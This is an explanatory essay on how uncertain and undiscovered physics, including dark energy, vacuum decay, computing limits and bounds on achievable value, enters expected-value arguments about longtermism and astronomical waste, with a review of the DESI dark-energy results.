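# How undiscovered physics should enter expected-value reasoning about the long-term future

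## The physics inside arguments about the long-term future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Its defenders usually argue that the future could contain far more people than the present, so a small improvement in its prospects may outweigh almost anything we can do for people alive today. How many people it could contain depends partly on how far ships can travel, how long galaxies stay within reach, and how much computing a unit of energy allows. Physicists can answer some of these questions well and others hardly at all. Undiscovered physics refers to the gaps in their knowledge, which include parameters nobody has measured, extrapolations of present theories that may fail, and laws nobody has conceived. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give these gaps when deciding where to put money and effort now.

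### Expected value and the size of the future

Such decisions are usually made by comparing expected values. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can fund either a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives or a vaccine project that has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 5,000 lives and otherwise saves none. The clinic has an expected value of 10 lives and the vaccine 50, so the vaccine ranks higher even though it will probably fail. Now suppose a biologist gives a one-in-a-million chance to an untested theory that implies the vaccine would save a billion people. This adds 1,000 lives to the vaccine's expected value, 20 times the original 50. Untested theories in physics can dominate estimates of the far future's value in the same way.

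Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the stronger thesis that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. Their benchmark for near-term good is the insecticide-treated bednet, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with the expected benefit to future lives, using population figures from Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*. If humanity stays on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species, about 10¹⁴ people are still to come, and $100 spent on preventing extinction does more good than $100 of nets if it lowers the risk by more than 2.5 parts in 10¹⁶. If humanity fills the Milky Way, with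 some 10³⁶ lives, the threshold drops to 2.5 parts in 10³⁸. Nobody can measure changes in risk of either size, so the argument depends heavily on the number of lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) finds that all the recent defences of longtermism it discusses appeal to this astronomical scale in some form.

### Astronomical waste

The best-known calculation starts from the fact that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that an advanced civilization could use this energy to support people living good lives, so that every year before it does so is a loss. He put a number on the loss as follows:

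1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With the resources of one star, a planet-sized computer could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, given molecular nanotechnology of a kind that engineers have outlined on paper.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little.
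4. The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

Bostrom gave a second figure for readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer. With 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. He added that the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

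Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, should still put safety ahead of speed. People alive now can change the date of settlement by years or decades, which is a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. An existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, forfeits nearly everything. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

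A simple model shows where the 10 million years come from. Let *S* be the value that a civilization could create from its resources if it started at once, *P* the probability that it survives to do so, *L* the time until the unused resources run out, and *d* the delay. If the resources drain away at a steady rate,

expected value = *P* × *S* × (1 − *d*/*L*).

If *L* is a billion years, a delay of 10 million years reduces the total by 1%, which is what a percentage point of *P* is worth when survival is almost certain. When survival is less likely, a percentage point is worth a longer delay. *S* matters a great deal in the comparison with bednets, but it multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the choice between safety and speed. *L* does affect that choice, because if the resources lasted only a thousand years, a percentage point of safety would justify a delay of only about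 ten years.

Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the loss from delay, but the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that many authors use the phrase for the loss from extinction.

An earlier estimate of the losses from delay had led to a call for haste. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Milan Ćirković describes a civilization whose astronomers believe their universe contains only ordinary matter. In such a universe, a signal can eventually reach any place, and a civilization can draw energy from ever larger volumes of space. Its people therefore see no need to hurry. They cultivate the arts and the quality of life and leave space settlement for later. Then new observations reveal a cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. This implies an event horizon, a boundary that no signal will ever cross, and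 a lowest temperature to which anything can cool without using energy. The civilization's goals have not changed, but it now has reason to start settling other stars early. Human astronomers made much the same discovery in the late 1990s.

Ćirković then estimated how many lives are lost by waiting. Starlight that escapes unused carries off energy that could have gone into processing information. Assuming that a civilization could have used a tenth of that energy, and that a human being amounts to 10²³ bits, he arrived at 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century, and he warned against too conservative an approach to space. Bostrom knew an abridged version of the paper and thought its assumption about usable energy far too generous for a lower bound, so he used computer designs instead. The two figures differ by more than eight orders of magnitude. This difference doesn't affect the choice between speed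 and safety, because the lives lost in an extinction grow in the same proportion as the lives lost to delay. The two conclusions differ because Ćirković left existential risk out of his estimate.

Two later disputes concern ethics more than physics, but they limit what can be concluded from the cosmic numbers. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist in any case, and after a long delay everyone now alive will have died before the benefits arrive. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that such a view requires balancing safety against speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the view to AI and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes the idea that people who care about the far future should work on existential risk alone. Its example is a world government that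 would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Someone who sought only to minimize existential risk would favour that government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future.

### The cosmic endowment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom later extended the calculation from one supercluster to the whole cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever use. In the box *How big is the cosmic endowment?*, he considers self-replicating probes that travel at 50% or 99% of the speed of light. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts the number of stars within reach at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. If a tenth of these stars have a habitable planet, and each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with lives of a century, then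 there are 10¹⁶ lives per planet and about 10³⁵ lives for 10²⁰ stars.

Counting digital minds raises the total. A Dyson sphere, a system of solar collectors around a star, could power computers with most of the star's output. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives a total of at least about 10⁸⁵ operations over the whole endowment, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. That comes to 10²⁷ operations for each life of a hundred subjective years.

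Bostrom presents only some of these numbers as lower bounds. He writes that the star counts are close to upper bounds, because nothing travels faster than light and the accelerating expansion of the universe puts all other stars out of reach. He gives the numbers of operations and digital lives as "at least" figures and expects the true numbers to be much larger, because a civilization might compute more efficiently, wait for the universe to cool, or find energy in dark matter. He also thinks the count of people on planets greatly understates how many biological people there could be, since builders could turn other matter into habitats. Newberry therefore reads both 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸ as minimums.

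So the estimate multiplies something near the largest possible number of stars by a deliberately modest yield per star. "At least" describes what a civilization could do if the physics is right and no one else has already taken the stars, and is not a forecast. Newberry, who gives separate estimates for futures of different extent, similarly points out that Bostrom counts possible lives rather than expected ones. The last row of the table refers to the affectable universe, the region that a signal or ship leaving Earth now could ever reach. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) takes its radius to be 16.6 billion light-years.

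| Where humanity settles | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Affectable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

In an expected-value calculation, the largest futures in the table outweigh the smaller ones. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50% chance of no future at all only halves the expected number of lives, while a 1% credence in a future of 10¹⁸ lives multiplies an estimate of 10¹⁴ by a hundred. On their figures, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² expected lives. New physics could add futures larger than any in the table, and these would dominate the calculation even at very low credence, which leads to the problem philosophers call fanaticism.

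### What the numbers assume about physics

Four physical premises stand behind the estimates:

- Nothing travels faster than light. Together with the expansion of the universe, this caps the number of stars.
- The expansion goes on accelerating. If dark energy weakened or vanished, galaxies now beyond reach might come within it.
- Computing costs heat. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This is the Landauer limit, and the 10⁸⁵ operations assume computers that run close to it.
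- Empty space lasts. Bostrom's calculation takes for granted that the vacuum, and with it the matter that stars and people are made of, survives for as long as the civilization does.

Getting from resources to value requires a further assumption. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources and that information processing is a good measure of the value a civilization could create. The paper notes an exception where value depends on contact across a whole civilization, for example through shared knowledge. Settling far beyond one's own supercluster then gains little, because the universe's accelerating expansion eventually cuts the settlements off from each other. In that case, revising the number of reachable galaxies would hardly change the stakes.

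### Sorting the unknowns

Undiscovered physics varies in kind and in the role it plays in a decision. It may be an unmeasured parameter, where the theory exists but a number in it is missing or imprecise. It may be an uncertain extrapolation, where physicists apply a well-tested theory far outside the conditions in which it was tested. Or it may be a law that nobody has conceived, with no theory to calculate with and no agreed list of possibilities.

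A physical fact can affect a decision by changing the stock of resources (*S* in the model above), the loss from delay (*d*/*L*) or the chance of losing everything (1 − *P*). A larger stock strengthens the case for long-term projects over bednets but doesn't change the balance between safety and speed. A greater loss from delay shifts that balance towards speed. A new way to lose everything shifts it towards safety if people can reduce the risk. If the hazard strikes at the same rate whatever anyone does, it only makes the future worth less.

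Most of the uncertainty about dark energy concerns unmeasured parameters. Astronomers know that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, but not whether the density of dark energy will stay constant. Dark energy matters to these arguments mainly because the rate at which galaxies move out of reach determines how much is lost by starting late. It also limits the total stock of resources, as in Ćirković's example of an imaginary civilization for which a single measurement ruled out an unlimited future.

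Reversible computation erases no information, so it escapes the Landauer limit except when it corrects errors or clears memory. The principle is well understood, but it is uncertain whether machines could run this way on a cosmic scale. If they could, each unit of energy would yield many more operations, and the total amount of computation available would grow. The Landauer limit also depends on temperature. Erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, so a civilization that has already gathered its energy may gain by waiting to use it. Delaying the use of resources can therefore have the opposite effect from delaying their collection.

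In vacuum decay, empty space would change to a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying what it reached. This is possible only if the present vacuum is metastable, meaning stable against small disturbances but not in the lowest-energy state. Whether the vacuum is metastable depends on parameters, namely the masses of known particles, and on whether present theory can be extrapolated to energies far above those of any experiment. Vacuum decay enters arguments about the long-term future as a chance of losing everything. Newberry treats spontaneous decay as negligible for a civilization confined to the Solar System. For one that might last ten trillion years in the Milky Way, Newberry puts the chance that decay never happens, or takes longer than that, at 50% or more, and so roughly halves the expected duration. A factor of two is tiny in a table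 that spans forty orders of magnitude. A decay that people could trigger would matter far more to a decision, because its probability would depend on what they did.

Laws that nobody has conceived could play any of these roles. One might permit faster-than-light travel or provide a new source of energy, and another might give somebody a cheap means of total destruction. Nobody can calculate how large their effects would be, so their weight in an expected-value estimate depends on the probability people assign them and on whether the value they could unlock has an upper limit. A proof that achievable value is finite would establish such a limit, but only as long as the physics it assumes holds.

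## Whether known physics makes achievable value finite

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that no decision can create more than a finite amount of value, unless physicists are wrong in fairly fundamental ways. They are responding to infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good or bad. If they are right, nobody needs to make such comparisons to decide what to do.

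### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. People can reach only a finite region, and can use it only for a finite time.
2. A finite region has a finite number of distinguishable states.
3. A value can guide a choice only if a brain, a computer or some other physical thing represents it.
4. The value of a decision depends only on what the decision changes.

Together these imply that a decision can make only a finite difference to the amount of value.

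The limit on distance comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe. A signal leaving now can reach places whose present distance is at most

*χ* = *c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), integrated from now into the infinite future,

where *c* is the speed of light and *a*(*t*) is the distance between far-apart galaxies at time *t*, relative to today. The integral is finite if *w*, the ratio of pressure to energy density for whatever dominates the universe, stays below −1/3. Sandberg and Manheim cite a measurement of −0.98 ± 0.06, far from that boundary. They put the horizon at 14.5 billion light-years, somewhat closer than the 16.6 billion given above, but the argument only needs the distance to be finite. The limit on time is less secure. They expect protons to decay and black holes to evaporate, leaving isolated particles that nobody can build with, but no experiment has ever detected a proton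 decaying.

The number of possible states is limited because storing more information in a region takes more energy, and enough energy turns the region into a black hole. One version of this limit, the Bekenstein bound, allows about 10¹⁰⁶ bits in the Milky Way and 10¹²² in the reachable universe. A memory of *N* bits has 2^*N* states, which here is an enormous but finite number. Sandberg and Manheim add that unlimited storage would make perpetual motion possible. A machine could sort fast molecules from slow ones forever and extract energy from the difference, because it would never have to use energy to clear its memory.

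The premise about representation is more philosophical. Choosing between two outcomes means comparing them, and with finitely many outcomes the best is only finitely many steps above the worst. Sandberg and Manheim think this holds even if value is an objective feature of the world, since a decision-maker must still estimate it. But the number of steps doesn't limit their size, and a finite brain can use a symbol for infinity. Sandberg and Manheim reply that having a word or symbol for infinity doesn't show that anyone can conceive of it well enough to base decisions on it. They add that they could not come up with a clear defence of the opposite view, but that doesn't show there is none.

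The last premise excludes everything beyond the horizon. It also excludes Boltzmann brains, because nothing anyone does now can change how many there will be or what they will experience. These are conscious brains that random fluctuations might assemble, in unlimited numbers, long after the stars have died. The one exception Sandberg and Manheim allow is an act that destroyed space itself, for example by setting off vacuum decay.

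A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the paper, objected that infinite effects may not require new physics. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of each person, someone who treats their choice as also determining what their copies do could count its effects infinitely many times. The premise therefore depends on counting only what a decision causes.

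### Growth at 2% for 100,000 years

Sandberg and Manheim begin with a claim that is easier to refute, that economic growth can continue indefinitely. At 2% a year, output after 100,000 years would be 1.02¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁶⁰, times its present level. In that time people could settle the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across, but could not get far beyond it. The galaxy and its surroundings have a mass of about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, so each kilogram would have to yield more than 10⁸¹⁷ times what the whole world produces today.

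To see what growth rates are possible, they imagine increasingly generous uses of this mass. They compare each total with $50 quadrillion, their figure for the present value of everything humanity produces, and work out the yearly return. (Discounting world output at 2%, as they do, actually gives a tenth of that figure, but the correction raises the rates by only about 0.002 percentage points.)

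| Use of the galaxy's mass | Total over 100,000 years | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, at its 2007 price | $1.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 0.075% |
| People who each produce $1 million a year | $4 × 10⁵¹ | 0.08% |
| People who each produce today's world output every year | $4 × 10⁵⁹ | 0.1% |
| People who each produce $10¹⁰⁰ a year | $4 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 0.3% |

Light needs at least 60,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy. Even if settlers took no longer than that, the return in the last case would be only about 0.5% a year.

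Over longer periods, the shape of the growth curve matters more than any of these figures. Settlers moving at the speed of light reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, so doubling the time multiplies the reachable matter by at most eight. Growth of 2% a year would multiply output by 10⁴³⁰ between year 50,000 and year 100,000. If output were proportional to the reachable volume, its annual growth rate would be 3/*t*, which is 2% after 150 years and 0.003% after 100,000.

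Economists often give future benefits less weight because money invested today would grow in the meantime. If growth must average well below 1% over such a long period, this reason justifies only a very low discount rate. This limit on growth doesn't affect discounting for the risk that the benefits never arrive.

The cubic limit assumes that each kilogram can have only limited value. In an appendix, Sandberg and Manheim point out that every extra bit of memory doubles the largest number a computer can store. If value were just a number in memory, it could grow exponentially until the matter ran out. Growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply value by about 10⁸⁶⁰, which has 861 digits, and a memory the size of the galaxy could hold a number with nearly 10¹⁰⁶ digits. So the finite number of states doesn't by itself rule out such growth. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that any sensible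 conception of value consists only of storing large numbers, but that is a judgement about value that physics doesn't settle.

### Goods said to be infinitely better

Some people hold that no amount of one good could make up for losing another, for example, that a human life is worth more than any number of bananas. Philosophers call such preferences lexical because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Sandberg and Manheim show that lexical preferences don't require infinite values in a finite universe, although they seem to.

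Suppose *A* is lexically better than *B*, and *B* than *C*, and the universe has room for at most *M* of each. Then the following score ranks all possible combinations correctly:

*U* = *N*(*C*) + (*M* + 1) × *N*(*B*) + (*M* + 1)² × *N*(*A*),

where *N* is the number of each good. If *M* is 9, the weights are 1, 10 and 100, and the score is an ordinary three-digit number. One *A* scores 100, which beats the 99 points for nine *B*s and nine *C*s. (Sandberg and Manheim print *M*² + 1 as the weight of *A*. This is slightly too small, since with *M* at 9 a single *A* would score only 82.) In their own example, someone who would never give up a banana for any number of blueberries makes the same choices as someone who values a banana at a few times 10⁴⁵ blueberries, because the Milky Way has too little mass to supply more. A human life that no number of bananas could outweigh comes out at less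 than 10¹⁰⁰ blueberries.

The construction works for choices between outcomes that are certain, but not for every choice between gambles. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, a 1% chance of one *A* is worth exactly one *C*. Someone who thinks *A* infinitely better than *C* would take the 1% chance, or even a one-in-a-billion chance, over any number of *C*s. A finite weight can match that preference only if there is a smallest probability that counts, and Sandberg and Manheim argue that there is one.

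Undiscovered physics causes a further difficulty, because the weights depend on *M*. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *The Upper Limit of Value*, one commenter pointed out that anyone who learned that the universe could hold more than they had thought would have to change their values to keep the same ranking. Normally, learning a fact changes what people expect from an act, not their values. Another commenter argued that someone who doesn't know the limits can't replace lexical preferences with finite numbers. Manheim accepted this and said it makes finding a bound important.

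### Whether physics could be wrong in the right way

For settlement to continue forever, the expansion of the universe would have to stop accelerating, protons would have to be stable, and none of the other processes that physicists expect to break up matter in the distant future could occur. Sandberg and Manheim consider this unlikely because several independent parts of physics would all have to be wrong. Faster-than-light travel alone would overcome the limit set by the cosmological horizon, but it would also allow time travel, which creates problems with cause and effect.

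Commenters suggested other routes to infinite value. If black holes produce new universes, as the physicist Lee Smolin has proposed, people could create more universes by making more black holes. If our universe is a simulation, the computer running it may exist in a world with different physics and far more computing power. Each route requires its own assumptions, but only one has to work, and the chance that at least one does is higher than the chance that any particular one does.

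The history of science gives a more general reason for doubt. According to the pessimistic induction, many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so we have no reason to think that today's successful theories are even approximately true. Sandberg and Manheim say they can't refute this argument, and acknowledge that many of the limits they use rest on the physics of information, which is poorly understood. They offer two replies.

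One reply is that science mostly accumulates. Newton and Einstein explained gravity further rather than abolishing it. This reply is good where theories have passed tests. Engineers still use Newton's equations for bridges, and any future theory will have to agree with those results. But a new theory need not preserve what an old one implied about untested conditions. Newton's mechanics set no maximum speed, and relativity introduced one without changing the predictions for slow objects. The limits on value concern such untested conditions, including horizons billions of light-years away and matter trillions of years old. The part of the reply that survives is that the induction gives us reason to expect physics to change, but no reason to expect the change to allow infinite storage.

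The other reply is that new theories have tended to tighten limits, as relativity did with speed and quantum mechanics did with measurement. The discovery of dark energy fits this pattern too, since it implied that most galaxies are permanently out of reach. But relativity also loosened a limit. It implies that a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about two billion times what burning a kilogram of petrol releases. A nineteenth-century estimate of the cosmic endowment based on chemical fuel would have been far too low. Sandberg and Manheim concede that some limits may loosen, but reply that even if most of the known limits fell, it would not follow that there are none.

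Relativity replaced one finite amount of energy with a larger one, so it reasonably supports the view that achievable value is finite. It gives much less support to any particular limit on that value. The history of physics also includes only a few major revolutions, so it can make infinite value seem unlikely but can't justify giving it a probability of zero.

### Conditional infinities

Sandberg and Manheim accept that it is reasonable to give a very small probability to physics that allows infinite value. They call the resulting infinities conditional, because they exist only if known physics turns out to be wrong in a way that allows them. The condition makes no difference to someone who maximizes expected value, since any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity.

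A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pressed this point, putting the probability that physics is wrong in a way that allows infinities at more than 0.1%. The commenter thought this was too large to dismiss under proposals to ignore extremely small probabilities. Manheim replied that physics would have to be wrong in "very specific ways", and that the evidence that limits exist is strong even where their exact values are uncertain. This is a reason to assign a probability below 0.1%, but the expectation would still be infinite at one in a trillion.

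Manheim also replied that anyone pursuing infinite value would have to bet everything on that one possibility and neglect the huge finite value that almost certainly exists. He finds this hard to accept, but expected value implies it. He and Sandberg acknowledge this in their conclusion, conceding that any chance of error in their argument makes the expected value infinite. The disagreement is therefore more about whether to maximize expected value in such cases than about physics.

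Sandberg and Manheim argue that a common defence of risk-neutrality fails for bets on the laws of physics. A person may prefer a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200, even though the gamble is worth $120 on average. If they expect many such offers, it makes more sense to gamble each time, because the wins and losses will average out. Bets on the laws of physics can't average out in this way, because the same laws apply to every decision. This removes one reason for maximizing expected value, though philosophers have others that don't depend on repetition.

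Conditional infinities may also be no help in choosing between acts. If every available act has some chance of leading to infinite value, every act has the same infinite expectation, and the calculation can't rank them. Ranking them would require knowing which act makes the infinite outcome more likely. For example, Manheim agreed that if Smolin's theory were true and the new universes were good, the best strategy might be to fill our universe with black holes. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that most choices don't involve such infinities and that finite decision theories should be enough. That is plausible for most everyday choices, but less so for deciding whether to look for such physics.

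### Finite values with an infinite expectation

The same commenter mentioned another problem, which is that an expectation can be infinite even if every possible outcome has finite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the classic case. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible prize adds $1 to the expectation. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expectation is infinite.

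Beliefs about physics could have the same shape. Suppose someone is sure that value has a finite ceiling but doesn't know where it is, and each time the possible ceiling doubles, the probability they give it falls by no more than half. The expected ceiling is then infinite, even though they are sure the actual one is finite. The expected ceiling is guaranteed to be finite only if a single limit holds under every possible set of laws or the probabilities fall fast enough, so showing that value is finite under each set is not enough. Manheim's reply about specific errors in physics has less force here, because this result doesn't require believing in an infinite universe.

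Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our actual prospects have this kind of problem. In his model, civilization spreads out in clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually isolates from one another, so no local disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out. In the simplified version he analyses, the total value is certain to be finite, but very large totals are too probable for the expectation to converge. Since life in these clusters might be good or bad on average, the good outcomes contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity. The expected value is therefore undefined, and expected value theory can't even rank saving a child's life above doing nothing.

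If Sandberg and Manheim are right about physics, there is only enough matter for a limited number of clusters, and the expectation becomes finite again. Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may well be impossible, but replies that we don't know it is. If we give any probability above zero to a prospect with an undefined expectation, the whole expectation is undefined. He thinks a stronger version of expected value theory can still compare such prospects.

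Even with a known ceiling on value, expected value would still depend heavily on very small probabilities. If the prizes in a St. Petersburg game are lives and the largest prize is 2^*N*, the expectation is *N* lives. Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives are about 2¹⁹³, so a ceiling at that level gives an expectation of 193 lives. If the ceiling were instead the largest number that the reachable universe can store, about 2 to the power of 10¹²², the expectation would be about 10¹²² lives. All but 193 of those expected lives would come from outcomes with a probability below 1 in 10⁵⁸.

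## Dark energy and the cost of delay

If the density of dark energy is constant, cosmologists can calculate quite precisely which galaxies a ship leaving Earth could ever reach, and how many of them would be out of reach if it left later. Since 2024 they have had some evidence, still disputed, that the density changes.

### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Gravity binds the Milky Way to the other 54 galaxies of the Local Group, so these will stay within reach. The space between the Local Group and everything else is expanding at an accelerating rate. If dark energy is constant, these distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. A light signal crosses the same number of light-years in each doubling period, but the galaxies along its path are twice as far apart as in the period before, so it passes only about half as many. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, so the signal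 can only ever pass a finite number of galaxies.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving now can reach places up to 16.5 billion light-years away, measured by their present distance. This affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year per year. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is

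3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds the yearly loss of reachable galaxies to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. A delay of 50 million years would put 1% of them out of reach, a billion years about 20%, and 10 billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable.

Slower ships would change the amount of matter a civilization could reach much more than the fraction of it lost with each year of delay. At 10% of the speed of light, a civilization could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but each year of delay would still put about one part in 5 billion of that matter out of reach.

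### The evidence that dark energy changes

Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its ratio of pressure to energy density. If *w* is exactly −1, the density stays constant as space expands. Above −1 the density falls, and below −1 it rises. To test for change, most researchers fit the formula

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. A constant density means *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0.

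The strongest evidence that dark energy changes over time comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. Astronomers measure how large that distance appears at different depths in the sky to reconstruct how fast space expanded at different times. They combine these measurements with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and often with a type of supernova whose true brightness they can estimate.

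Physicists state the strength of such a result in standard deviations, or σ. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a deviation of at least 3σ about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5σ, which has a probability of less than one in a million, before they announce a discovery. DESI's first-year data, released in 2024, deviated from constant dark energy by 2.6σ when combined with the microwave background, and by 2.5σ to 3.9σ with supernovae added, depending on the catalogue. With the three-year data, released in 2025, the deviation was 3.1σ without supernovae and 2.8σ to 4.2σ with them. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that the highest value fell from 4.2σ to 3.2σ after astronomers recalibrated the supernovae behind it.

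Analyses from 2026 mostly come out near 3σ:

- Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, used the complete Dark Energy Survey, a separate project with a telescope in Chile. Its own data deviate from a constant by 2.2σ. Adding DESI and the microwave background raises this to 3.0σ.
- *Supernovae Unite* (2026) merged two large catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae and found 3.3σ in combination with the other data.
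- Wong (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, added quasars whose light reaches Earth by several paths of different length. Together with DESI and supernovae, they disfavour *w* = −1 by 2.3σ to 2.5σ.

These results are not independent confirmations, because all the combined figures rely on DESI's distances and most also use overlapping sets of supernovae.

Critics usually question the supernova data, because a small error in comparing nearby and distant supernovae can look like a change in dark energy. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev 2026) works out how accurate the calibration must be to rule this out. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) found that leaving out nearby supernovae substantially weakens the signal in the first-year data. But the three-year data deviate from a constant even without supernovae, and Abbott and colleagues still found a 2.6σ deviation after removing theirs.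 Calibration errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole signal.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the method of analysis. Allowing dark energy to change adds two adjustable numbers to the model, and a more flexible model nearly always fits better. Bayesian comparisons penalize this flexibility, and *Supernovae Unite* found only a weak preference for change when it used one. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tried five formulas for *w* and three supernova catalogues, and found a preference for change that ranged from 2.1σ to 3.7σ.

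Experts disagree about what to conclude from DESI's result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" by it. The cosmologist George Efstathiou notes that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but says, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong." DESI has completed its planned five-year survey, with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and will continue observing into 2028 (EarthSky, 2026).

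### From past measurements to the future

Even a 5σ result would describe only the past, and the future depends on how the change continues. A typical fit to DESI's data has *w*₀ near −0.7 and *w*ₐ near −1, which gives *w* = *a* − 1.7. *w* then passes −1/3 when distances have grown by about 37%, roughly 5 billion years from now, and dark energy stops driving acceleration. After that, *w* rises without limit and dark energy almost disappears, so every galaxy would be reachable if the formula held indefinitely.

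Few cosmologists would take the formula's predictions for the distant future literally. Researchers chose it because it is simple and describes the recent past well, and no physical theory supports extending it that far. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) calls the long-run behaviour odd and looks for physical models that match the data without it. *ΛCDM* (2025) adds that, if the fit were right, we would be living at a very special time, shortly after dark energy suddenly appeared and then disappeared.

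Physical models of the same data can imply the opposite future. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) explain the measurements with a very light hypothetical particle and a cosmological constant that is probably negative. A negative constant pulls space together, so the expansion eventually reverses and ends in a "big crunch". In their best fit, the universe lasts 33 billion years in total, which leaves about 19 billion. Gialamas fitted a different model and found a 93.8% probability that its dark energy eventually turns negative. That figure holds only if the model and its starting assumptions are right, so it isn't a 93.8% chance of a crunch.

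*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) divides the possibilities for dark energy after DESI into three. It might recover its strength and tear everything apart, fade towards zero while staying positive, or turn negative and cause a collapse. The table adds the standard case of a constant density and separates slow weakening from disappearance. The figures for weakening and strengthening use Ord's cosmological parameters, with *w* fixed at −0.9 and −1.1 respectively.

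| Dark energy | Stock of resources | Lost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (*w* = −1) | 20 billion galaxies | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| Weakening slowly (*w* = −0.9) | 33 billion galaxies | 1 part in 6.5 billion |
| Vanishing | No limit on the number of galaxies | Close to zero |
| Strengthening (*w* = −1.1) | 13 billion galaxies, for about 115 billion years | 1 part in 4.8 billion |
| Turning negative | Whatever settlers can reach and use before the collapse | About 1 part in 5 billion, with 19 billion years left |

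The rate for the last row comes from a rough calculation. It assumes that settlers spread at a steady speed and that the value they create is proportional to the volume they occupy and the time they have to use it. The total value then grows with the fourth power of the time remaining, so losing one year out of 19 billion reduces it by about four parts in 19 billion, or one in 5 billion.

In the other rows with a finite stock, the fraction lost each year is 3/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the affectable universe in light-years. This holds whatever dark energy does later, because the radius is now shrinking by one light-year per year. A larger affectable universe therefore loses a smaller share each year. If the density of dark energy dropped immediately to 1% of its present value and stayed there, the radius would grow to about 85 billion light-years. The stock would be about 140 times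 larger, and the yearly loss would fall to one part in 28 billion.

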